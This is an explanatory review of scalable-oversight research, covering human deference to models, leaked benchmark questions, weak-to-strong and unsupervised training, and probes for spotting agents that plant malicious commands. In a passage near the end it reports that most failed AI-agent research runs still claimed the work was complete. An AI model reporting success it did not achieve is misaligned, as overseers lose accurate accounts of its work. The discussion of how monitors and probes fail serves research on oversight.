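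| Model's accuracy | Know or defer | Gain over people alone (points) | Gain over the model alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 75.6% | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 65.6% | 80.4% | 23.2 | 14.8 |
| 80% | 88.6% | 31.4 | 8.6 |
| 95% | 97.1% | 39.9 | 2.1 |

Uplift over unaided people more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, while people's own contribution almost disappears. A laboratory that compared assisted people only with unaided people would report that its protocol worked better with every new model, even if people were contributing less each time.

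For this reason, researchers should also compare a protocol with deference, in which the supervisor accepts whatever the model says. Deference takes no skill and scores exactly what the model scores, so a protocol that does worse reduces accuracy. The usual form of consultancy doesn't work as this baseline, because a person who always agrees with the consultant scores only 50%. Recchia and colleagues instead recommend open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. They knew of no published experiment in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

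Deference can score well and still be useless as oversight. Someone who always defers never catches an error, and a developer who used their verdicts for training would reward every answer equally. People also defer because the model has usually been right, which can only be established on questions with known answers. On research judgments, *k* is close to zero, so know-or-defer becomes deference to a model whose accuracy nobody has measured.

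### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments using questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Each question had two options. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right exactly 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

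Study 1 had 192 participants, recruited online, who answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a new probability. The instructions included the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful. Half also saw two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer, before they began.

Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, which is still significantly below the model's own 75%. They would have done better on average by ignoring the conversation and copying the model's answers.

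Participants correctly answered 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. Their overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right. So in every 100 questions, they correctly answered about 9 that the model got wrong and missed about 13 that it got right.

The researchers read all 72 rescues. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. Another 12 were due to causes such as mistaken entries, or to participants who had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together information from the model. Those 40 were real oversight, but they covered only about a fifth of the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a competently deceptive model or one with consistent false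 beliefs.

Seeing arguments for both answers did not significantly raise accuracy overall. The group that saw them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model, while the other group scored 69%, which was significantly worse. But where the model was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were right more often. The researchers had not planned this analysis, though Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with weak AI judges. The result suggests that average accuracy can hide the benefit that matters most for oversight, because a model that is right three-quarters of the time gives people three times as many chances to reject a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

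Participants who didn't see the arguments also gave more accurate probabilities, because they trusted the model more and the model was usually right. An experimenter who judged the two versions by the accuracy of those probabilities would have preferred the one that encouraged people to defer to the model.

### Online research after seeing the answer

Study 1 gave people about seven minutes per question and no outside sources. In the more demanding Study 2, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 each. They gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The team had reworded or newly written the test questions so that nobody could find an answer by searching for the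 exact wording.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Study 1** | |
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| After talking to it | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and talking to it | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| **Study 2** | |
| Model's answer, then online research | 74% |
| Model's answer and research guidance, then online research | 73% |
| Online research alone (10 people) | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

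The guidance made no significant difference overall. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance scored 72% and those without it scored 74%. The researchers then paid later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer and let them stop when more searching seemed pointless, and the gap disappeared. The guidance itself was part of the problem. For the 12 items that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

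After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them tell the two apart. But guidance did not improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. It only made people less ready to accept the model's answer when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants' notes fit this explanation. Several took the lack of contradictions as proof that the model was right, and one, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." A lack of contradictions isn't evidence when people search mainly for support, though some increase in confidence would be reasonable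 if a fair search found nothing against an answer that was probably right.

The ten people who worked without AI scored as well on average as the others, and two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answer lowered anyone's score, but the comparison suggests that much of the accuracy in the main groups could have come from the web. Participants making a research judgment with no published answer would also lack that source.

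These results cover two simple protocols and models from 2023. Neither study tested a debate with several rounds, and Recchia and colleagues say their findings tell us little about scalable oversight in general. But the more recent experiment by Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People improved mostly by accepting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong.

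Researchers can at least measure what people already believe. Study 1 recorded a first answer before each conversation, and Carro and colleagues did the same before each debate, so the researchers could tell whose mind changed and in which direction.

### Test questions in the training text

A model's memory is harder to measure. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a paper from March 2026, lists how test questions get into training text. Developers may collect a benchmark's files along with the rest of the web, or pick up its questions from blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions. Later training on question-and-answer data can add more, and some developers may include test questions on purpose. Deleting exact copies does not solve the problem, because paraphrases keep the original question's structure.

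*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for test questions in four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the options and the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if all its parts matched the original.

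| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| TriviaQA | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |

Oversight researchers use these tests, and the risk depends heavily on the model. Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. This adjustment penalizes models for leaked questions they might have solved anyway, but it also misses cases where a model remembers an answer without reciting the whole question word for word.

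Leading models from American companies have the problem too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company dropped a well-known test made of real software bugs. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it.

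Memorized answers affect an oversight experiment differently depending on which model remembers them. If an AI judge remembers them, it needs no help, so the baseline rises and the protocol looks less useful than it is. Researchers can detect this by asking the judge each question directly, as Carro and colleagues point out, but that doesn't show what the assistant or debater remembers.

Suppose an assistant has memorised the answers to 34.6% of a test's questions and gets half of the rest right. It scores about 67%, and so does anyone who always defers to it. If people score 40% alone, the measured uplift is 27 points. On new questions of the same difficulty, the assistant would score 50%, so people who deferred to it in the same way would gain only 10 points.

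New questions remove some of this advantage. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three guessed the missing parts correctly much less often for newly written questions than for those in existing benchmarks. But people who write new questions usually draw on established knowledge because they need to be sure of the answers, so a model that has never seen a question may still have read the fact that answers it.

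## Do clean datasets flatter training without reliable labels?

The protocols described so far help people judge a model's answers. Developers can also change how they train the model, hoping it will do well even on tasks for which nobody can supply reliable labels (marks showing which answers are right). Researchers study three versions of this idea.

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker model, which stands in for people. In easy-to-hard generalization, people label only questions they can answer reliably, such as school science, and researchers check whether the trained model also improves on hard ones, such as university science. In unsupervised elicitation, nobody supplies labels. An algorithm searches for answers that the model estimates fit together well, and the model trains on those.

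Every version of training without reliable labels assumes that the model has already learned the relevant knowledge from ordinary text, so the extra training only has to get the model to use it. Researchers test whether the training worked by comparing the model's answers with an answer key, which means they too can only run their tests on tasks whose answers can be checked.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

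Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the experiments that most later work builds on. They used OpenAI models related to GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. In the language tasks, they trained a small model on correct labels for half of the examples, had it label the other half, and then trained a larger model on those labels. To measure the best the larger model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels and called that score the ceiling.

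They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, a strong model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%. The strong model has recovered 10 of the 20 points in the gap, for a value of 0.5. A value of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor. Anthropic's AI agents later optimised this measure.

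Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. In 22 public language datasets, the model had to classify a piece of text, for example by labelling a proposed answer as right or wrong. In chess puzzles, it had to find the best next move. In preference data from the training of ChatGPT, it had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
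|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest models | Rewarding the strong model for trusting its own confident answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% where the gap between models was widest |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
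| Preference data | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training on the conversations themselves, ignoring which reply people preferred, which added 10 to 20 points |

The strong models nearly always beat their supervisors, even though they learned from labels that contained the supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues called this encouraging, but they also concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models far more capable than people, because a large part of the gap usually remained.

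The design of the language test may have contributed to the best result. The team turned every language dataset into yes-or-no questions and, where one answer made up more than 55% of the examples, dropped examples until the two answers were equally common. The method that rewarded confidence used this balance by treating exactly half of the strong model's answers in each training batch as "yes".

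Suppose a laboratory used the same setting to train a detector on 100 command sequences, two of them malicious. The method would push the model towards calling half the sequences malicious, including at least 48 harmless ones. Burns and colleagues noted that, for unbalanced data, developers should base that share on the weak model's predictions. They also reported that rewards of this kind worked poorly when one answer was much more common than the other.

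The performance gap recovered can also be positive when training on weak labels makes a model worse. For example, a chess model might score 55% with no extra training and 50% after training on puzzles labeled by a supervisor that scores 40%. If the ceiling is 80%, the model has recovered 10 of the 40 points between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, or 25% of the gap, even though the training lowered its score. In some of the chess experiments, strong models trained by much weaker ones scored below the same models without that training.

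### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, avoided this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained model's score. Their metric, "supervision gap recovered", divides the improvement on hard questions from training on easy data by the improvement from training on hard data. In the chess example, it would be −20%.

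The study used four sets of questions, covering school science, school arithmetic, general knowledge that requires combining facts, and science at high-school and college level. It ranked their difficulty by measures such as school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. Training on easy questions usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard ones did, even when the training was only ten solved examples shown to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, before each question. Easy data sometimes worked better than hard data, because people label it more accurately. When the researchers put errors into 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones, the model did better on hard questions after learning from the easy data.

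The model recovered less of the gap on college questions when its examples were easier. It recovered 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues also noted that they could use only questions that people had already labelled reliably, and that the results might not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

The later paper *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found much less transfer. Kordi and colleagues argued that a question people find easy may be hard for a model, so they estimated difficulty from the public test results of more than 4,000 models. They split each of six datasets into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. Models improved mainly on groups of similar difficulty, and sometimes scored below the untrained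 model on distant groups. Kordi and colleagues concluded that earlier work may have overestimated transfer.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams sorted the questions differently. The number of reasoning steps in a school arithmetic problem predicted its difficulty for models fairly well (a correlation of 0.49), but this was not true of a set of competition-style mathematics problems (−0.08). Difficulty for people matters more for oversight, since people can supply reliable labels only for questions they find easy, and this favours Hase and colleagues' way of sorting. But Burns and colleagues also used difficulty for people when they trained models on easy chess puzzles, and they saw no improvement on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher, which are hard for most players.

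Target judgments may also differ from training examples in form as well as difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simple versions of a task, and most training methods also improved results on more complicated versions in the same form. Transfer to the same procedure in a different form was close to zero or negative, although a two-stage curriculum of training examples improved it. A laboratory that trains a model on exam questions and then asks it to weigh evidence about safety changes both the form and the difficulty of the task.

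Bowkis and colleagues discuss a larger version of the easy-to-hard bet, in which developers keep adding tasks with verifiable answers to a model's training until its skill extends to tasks that are hard to supervise. If this transfer were predictable, nobody would need to evaluate the model on the hard-to-supervise tasks. They doubt that such transfer will happen, and they do not count models' writing skill as evidence for it because people can supervise writing well.

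### Training with no labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained language models without existing labels. Their algorithm randomly labels a few examples, typically eight, then adds more one at a time. The model estimates the most likely label for each one given all the other labels, and the algorithm mostly keeps changes that make the labels easier to predict from one another. It also enforces simple logical rules. For example, two solutions to a problem cannot both be correct if they reach different numbers.

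This did as well as training on correct labels at checking school arithmetic and at spotting common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, a set of paired replies to users' requests, it beat training on the judgments of individual paid raters. Wen and colleagues also used it to work out which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

The researchers were at first suspicious of such good results, so they repeated the experiment on data files with no labels in them. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code. But a follow-up by other researchers found that it was easy to do well on these datasets.

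Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, showed a model a few examples with random labels before each question. On school arithmetic, this raised accuracy by about 10 points to around 61%, while examples with correct labels raised it to about 68%. Across the datasets, random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between no examples and many correct ones. Much of the benefit of training on these tasks therefore comes from showing the model what kind of question it faces. A simple method that reused the model's own predictions and enforced logical rules recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

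These methods did much worse relative to training on correct labels when the training set was larger. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points. The accuracy of the methods without labels mostly stayed about the same, and for some it fell to between 50% and 55%, close to guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model learns something new from large training sets that it cannot get from its existing beliefs.

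They also found that the logic rule for TruthfulQA used the answer key, so nobody could write such a rule for a question without a key. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule required every wrong answer to a question to receive the same label. A model that recognised London as a capital would therefore mark the others wrong too, without having to consider them.

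When Shrivastava and colleagues ran Wen and colleagues' algorithm on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had finished 256 examples. A researcher with an answer key can see the peak and stop there, but in real use nobody would know that the labels had become worse.

### Three features of the usual datasets

Much of the same team then ran the most direct test of whether the datasets make these methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) identified three convenient features of the datasets. First, truth is the most salient pattern in the data for the model, so an algorithm that looks for the clearest pattern finds truth. Second, the training examples contain about as many right answers as wrong ones. Third, every example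 has a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lacked one of these features and tested a range of existing methods on them.

Some methods put examples before a question. Others use a probe, a simple formula that scores how true a claim is from the numbers inside the model as it processes the claim.

| Method | Where its answers come from |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The question alone |
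| Random examples | A few examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapped examples | Examples that the model itself labelled in earlier rounds |
| Contrast-consistent search | A probe that gives a claim and its denial opposite, confident scores |
| Principal component probe | A probe that follows the largest difference between claims and their denials |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the size of numbers |

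To see what was possible, the team also tried examples and probes with correct labels for the hard task. It used two of Meta's open models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for most of the tests and the 70-billion-parameter version for the questions that have no answer. It gave both models the test on malicious commands.

#### When something stands out more than truth

For the first test, Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to school arithmetic problems, one right and one wrong, and attached a distracting cue to one of them at random. In the sycophancy version, the prompt included the words "a professor said the answer is" followed by the number from the chosen solution. In other versions, the chosen solution had extra exclamation and question marks, or a different tense. Since the choice was random, the cues were unrelated to which solution was right.

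The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Odd punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The team's explanation is that the model is more sensitive to an authority's opinion than to grammar, so methods that look for the clearest pattern are more likely to find that opinion.

The same thing happened with cues that occur naturally. One dataset contains political statements that fact-checkers have rated and researchers have labelled as left-wing or not. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method did reasonably well. When it asked whether the statement was correct, most methods still sorted statements by politics. Only the methods that combined many principal component probes sorted them by correctness. In a set of online comments, nearly every method tracked toxicity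 at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. Bootstrapped examples were the exception, and combining probes did not help here.

Burns and colleagues had already tested an extreme case by adding the weak supervisor's label to every question, so that the strong model could copy it. The share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% on average, and from about 80% to 4.6% for the method that rewards confidence.

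A model that listens to professors will usually do well on questions where experts are reliable, so a critic could call the arithmetic test unfair. But on a hard-to-supervise task, a method that follows expert opinion would also learn the mistakes that experts share. The random cue imitates this situation on problems that the researchers can still score.

#### When nearly every example is safe

The second test varied the balance of safe and malicious training examples. A company that wants to catch an AI agent planting malicious code will have thousands of harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues used 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4o mini had either done an administrator's task or tried to download and run harmless test malware. They trained methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or all of the sequences were safe.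 They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

With 99% or 100% safe training examples, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model. It was trained only on the number comparisons, so the mix of commands could not affect it. With the smaller model, it scored 0.67, while contrast-consistent search had scored 0.75 with a balanced set.

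In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the team said that the methods did poorly even on balanced sets, partly because distracting features such as answer length stood out. Another feature may have made it easier than it should be to separate safe sequences from malicious ones. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could partly tell them apart by who wrote them.

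In the same test on school arithmetic, contrast-consistent search and the principal component probe did at least as well when every training example was a wrong solution as they did with a balanced set. This was surprising because, before training, these methods subtract the average from all the claims and, separately, from all their denials. If every claim is false and every denial is true, this should also remove the difference between true and false, so the probes should fail. Canavan and colleagues did not explain why the probes worked anyway. When every training example was a correct solution, the probes did clearly worse, as the team had expected. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of imbalance from the subtraction argument alone.

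#### When some questions have no answer

For the third test, the team mixed arithmetic solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low, and the political claims in the middle, since it would have no basis for judging them correct or incorrect.

Canavan and colleagues measured this with "relative confidence", the share of the total spread in the scores that comes from the spread among the arithmetic solutions. It is 50% if the method treats both kinds of question alike and 100% if every political score is exactly in the middle. Every method without correct labels scored below 60%. When the two groups have the same average score, 60% means that the political scores spread about four-fifths as widely as the arithmetic ones.

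Some of these methods scored above 0.8 at telling right from wrong arithmetic, so a laboratory that tested only on arithmetic would have seen nothing wrong with them. But the method with bootstrapped examples marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. It gave confident verdicts on questions that have no correct answer, much like protocol A with its 40 baseless verdicts. A few methods failed more simply, by learning to tell arithmetic from politics.

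#### How far these results reach

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They combined many probes, and they trained probes on unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones at the same time. These sometimes did better than the existing methods, but no method performed well under all three changes.

The team did not test methods that retrain the whole model, or any weak-to-strong method, so the results do not show how well Burns and colleagues' approach would work. The models were also small by current standards, and some of the data were artificial, especially the mixture of arithmetic and politics. In real use, answerable and unanswerable questions would look more alike, which would stop a method from separating them by subject but might make overconfidence harder to notice. The team thinks most of its datasets are still more realistic than those in earlier tests of this kind.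 These methods would be most useful where nobody has an answer key, so a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

### Is crispness what matters?

Burns and colleagues asked why weak-to-strong training did so much better on language datasets than on preference data, and left the question open. The obvious possible explanation is that a science question has one right answer, while people can reasonably disagree about which of two replies is better. If that is the reason, good results on exam questions would be weak evidence that the training works for fuzzy judgments.

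The evidence does not fit well with the idea that clean datasets make this training look better than it is. Chess is about as clear-cut as a task can be, yet when the weakest models supervised the strongest, the strongest did little better than their supervisors. Four of the language datasets were about ethics, but Burns and colleagues left the datasets' names out of their results, so readers can't tell whether models did worse on those four.

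Wen and colleagues' results point the same way. There is no clear-cut test for which reply is more helpful, but their method judged this better than individual raters did. The method did no better than guessing on a task they designed, in which the better of two poems was always the one that contained the word "sun". Anyone who knows that rule can check it in seconds, but the model had no basis for linking the word to quality. They also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, using feedback that did not rely on human labels. It scored about as well overall as a version trained on human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding, the reverse of what we would expect if the method worked best where answers are easy to check. Another of Anthropic's models gave the scores, so they show how well the assistant matched that model's standards.

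A better explanation is that these methods work when the intended concept already stands out to the model. This explains the poems and the effect of the professor, and it fits the preference data, where reading the conversations first, without seeing which replies people preferred, improved the result. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that training a model on its own consistent answers succeeds when the model's starting assumptions are already close to the process that produced the data.

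The difference between the two models also matters. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that, in image recognition, strong models recovered much of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as good as the ceiling, and steadily less as the supervisor fell behind. Burns and colleagues' chess results fit that pattern, but their other results did not. On the language datasets, larger models recovered more, and on preference data they recovered little even from supervisors close to them in size. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, attributes the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and what the training rewards.

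Familiarity may also have helped, because the models had probably read questions on the web like those in the language datasets. To check, Burns and colleagues used an image model that had never seen labels of any kind. Its supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered about 41% of the gap. The effect therefore doesn't require familiar questions, although they may enlarge it.

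If training without reliable labels depends on how salient the truth is to the model, testing it on checkable tasks can still mislead researchers. People agree on the answers to most questions that have answer keys, and a model trained on human writing is most likely to represent the truth clearly on those questions. On a question such as whether ten safety papers share a hidden assumption, the view researchers usually express may be more salient to the model than the right answer.

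### Newer methods, similar tests

Later weak-to-strong work has mostly improved the methods and kept the testing procedure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual three steps, which need correct labels to train both the supervisor and the strong model used as the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies a problem closer to real use, in which supervisors label examples unlike those they were trained on and their accuracy varies widely. In the paper's method, the strong model learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors. In most cases it gave the best supervisor the most weight, without using any correct labels. This could help a laboratory with several flawed supervisors, as long as at least one is good.

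*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that learning which of a weak teacher's labels to trust gives results almost as good as training on correct labels. It measured success against correct labels in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. One simpler method it used for comparison kept only the examples on which two weak teachers agreed. On a hard-to-supervise task, that filter would also keep the teachers' shared mistakes.

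*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applied Wen and colleagues' algorithm to moral judgments because correct labels for them are hard to construct. But the experiments used three benchmark datasets, so someone had already collected the questions for testing.

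## Do results carry over to judgments nobody can check?

A laboratory that relies on any of these experiments to make hard research decisions is assuming that the results will hold on questions without answer keys.

The assumption that results carry over has two versions. The first is that a protocol's benefit carries over, so if debate helps people judge stories, it will also help them judge safety research. The second is that a model's skill carries over, so a model trained on mathematics and code will also become good at weighing evidence. The second matters for oversight because a model with sound judgment would make fewer mistakes for supervisors to catch and could do some of the supervising itself.

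### The case for carry-over

Some people expect skills learned on a growing range of checkable tasks to spread to other work, and Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides some support. Its agents worked on ten alignment failures, each scored on three to five benchmarks at once. The study combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, where an ordinary average would give 53%. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Variety in the training tasks therefore seems to matter, but the unseen benchmarks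 could also be scored, so they don't test judgments nobody can check.

Models already do some fuzzy work well. Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Claude models had been passing the Anthropic alignment team's research brainstorming interview since Claude Sonnet 3.7. Carlsmith thought the frontier models of early 2025 were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

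Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has pointed out that societies keep discovering new truths, partly because some ideas solve practical problems or predict experiments and others don't. Rewarding a model for outcomes might push it towards new truths in the same way. Hubinger did not think outcomes explained all progress, since philosophy advances without experiments. He also credited people who work on a problem in good faith and share what they find, and markets, which pay people for being right early.

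The last argument, which motivates critique, is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. A supervisor who could never have spotted the hole in a safety argument may recognise it without an answer key once a model points it out. But this requires a flaw that somebody can locate, and the prime-number example has no such flaw. It also requires a judge who will accept the criticism, which physicists who believed in the aether might not have done.

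### Open-ended work that experts can still judge

Bowkis and colleagues discount models' skill at writing as evidence because people are good at judging writing. The brainstorming interview has the same weakness, because the team that graded it could presumably tell a good research idea from a bad one.

Models also do worse on open-ended work than on checkable work when experts can judge both. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the tests the evaluation group METR uses to track how long a task AI can complete. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical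 arguments.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that are not. They point out that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use the first kind. Their own evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a computing budget and the same starting points as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent did a good deal of engineering and wrote two papers. The human teams reviewed them and gave them scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

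One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, described a mistake that no automatic test would have caught. The agent had tried a few ways of using signals from inside a model, and when none worked, it concluded that no such method could work. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were judging rival work on their own research questions. But most of the people the researchers surveyed had also expected the agent to fail, mainly for lack of creativity and judgment.

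*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of this field, reports that 849 runs failed in the same study, across ten models from different developers, and that 641 of them still ended with a message that the work was complete. The survey also describes an older experiment in which reviewers, judging from the ideas alone, found a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers, though less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects.

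These results concern models' skills, so they don't show that debate or critique would fail on open-ended work. They also come from tasks that experts could judge, at least afterwards. If skill carries over only partly to tasks that experts can judge, there is little reason to assume that it carries over fully to judgments that nobody can score. The gap may close, since models improve quickly, but researchers can observe this only on work that somebody can evaluate.

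### Training on a substitute task

Suppose a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues call the desired task the true task. The developer can't reliably score such designs, so it trains the model on a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. The proxy might be predicting the results of existing honesty tests.

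This might work, because both tasks involve predicting how models behave, and a model that predicts the tests well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest. But if the existing tests mostly catch clumsy lies, the model will learn to predict clumsy lies. Its score could then rise from 60% to 90% without its experiments getting any better at exposing a careful liar, and the developer would see only the higher score.

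For results to carry over, success on the proxy must correlate with success on the true task during training, and both that correlation and the model's skill must hold in real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the shift to real use, because developers can keep training a model on data from its real work. Their main concern is whether success on the two tasks correlates in the first place, which nobody can measure without a way to score the true task.

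Two ways have been suggested to establish that results on a proxy carry over to the true task. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict which proxies work, or they could find a better way to evaluate the true task, perhaps with an oversight protocol. The first requires a theory that researchers don't yet have. The second requires a protocol that already works on the true task, so a laboratory can't use it to justify trusting a protocol it has tested only on checkable tasks.

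### Agents that raised a crisp score

Anthropic's automated researchers for the weak-to-strong problem show how far a model can get with a good proxy. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built them from copies of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The experiments used small open models, a supervisor of about 0.5 billion parameters and a student of about 4 billion, so that each training run took less than two hours. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They sent predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned only the performance gap recovered.

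The main dataset was pairs of chat replies, and the student had to predict which reply people preferred. The human researchers closed 23% of the gap, and the agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and described it as unusually well suited to automation. The company also hoped that if the agents found methods that worked across many subjects, researchers could use them to train models on tasks that are hard to verify, such as deciding the scope of a research project. That plan depends on the methods carrying over to such tasks, since nobody could calculate the gap recovered on project scoping without a set of correct answers.

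The first tests of carry-over had mixed results, even on tasks with checkable answers. The best method recovered about half as much of the gap in coding as in mathematics, though even in coding it recovered twice as much as the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, and those were much weaker for code. The failure on Claude Sonnet 4 is weak evidence about the agents' other methods, because Wen and colleagues tested only one method on that model and suspected that their way of eliciting its preferences was too crude.

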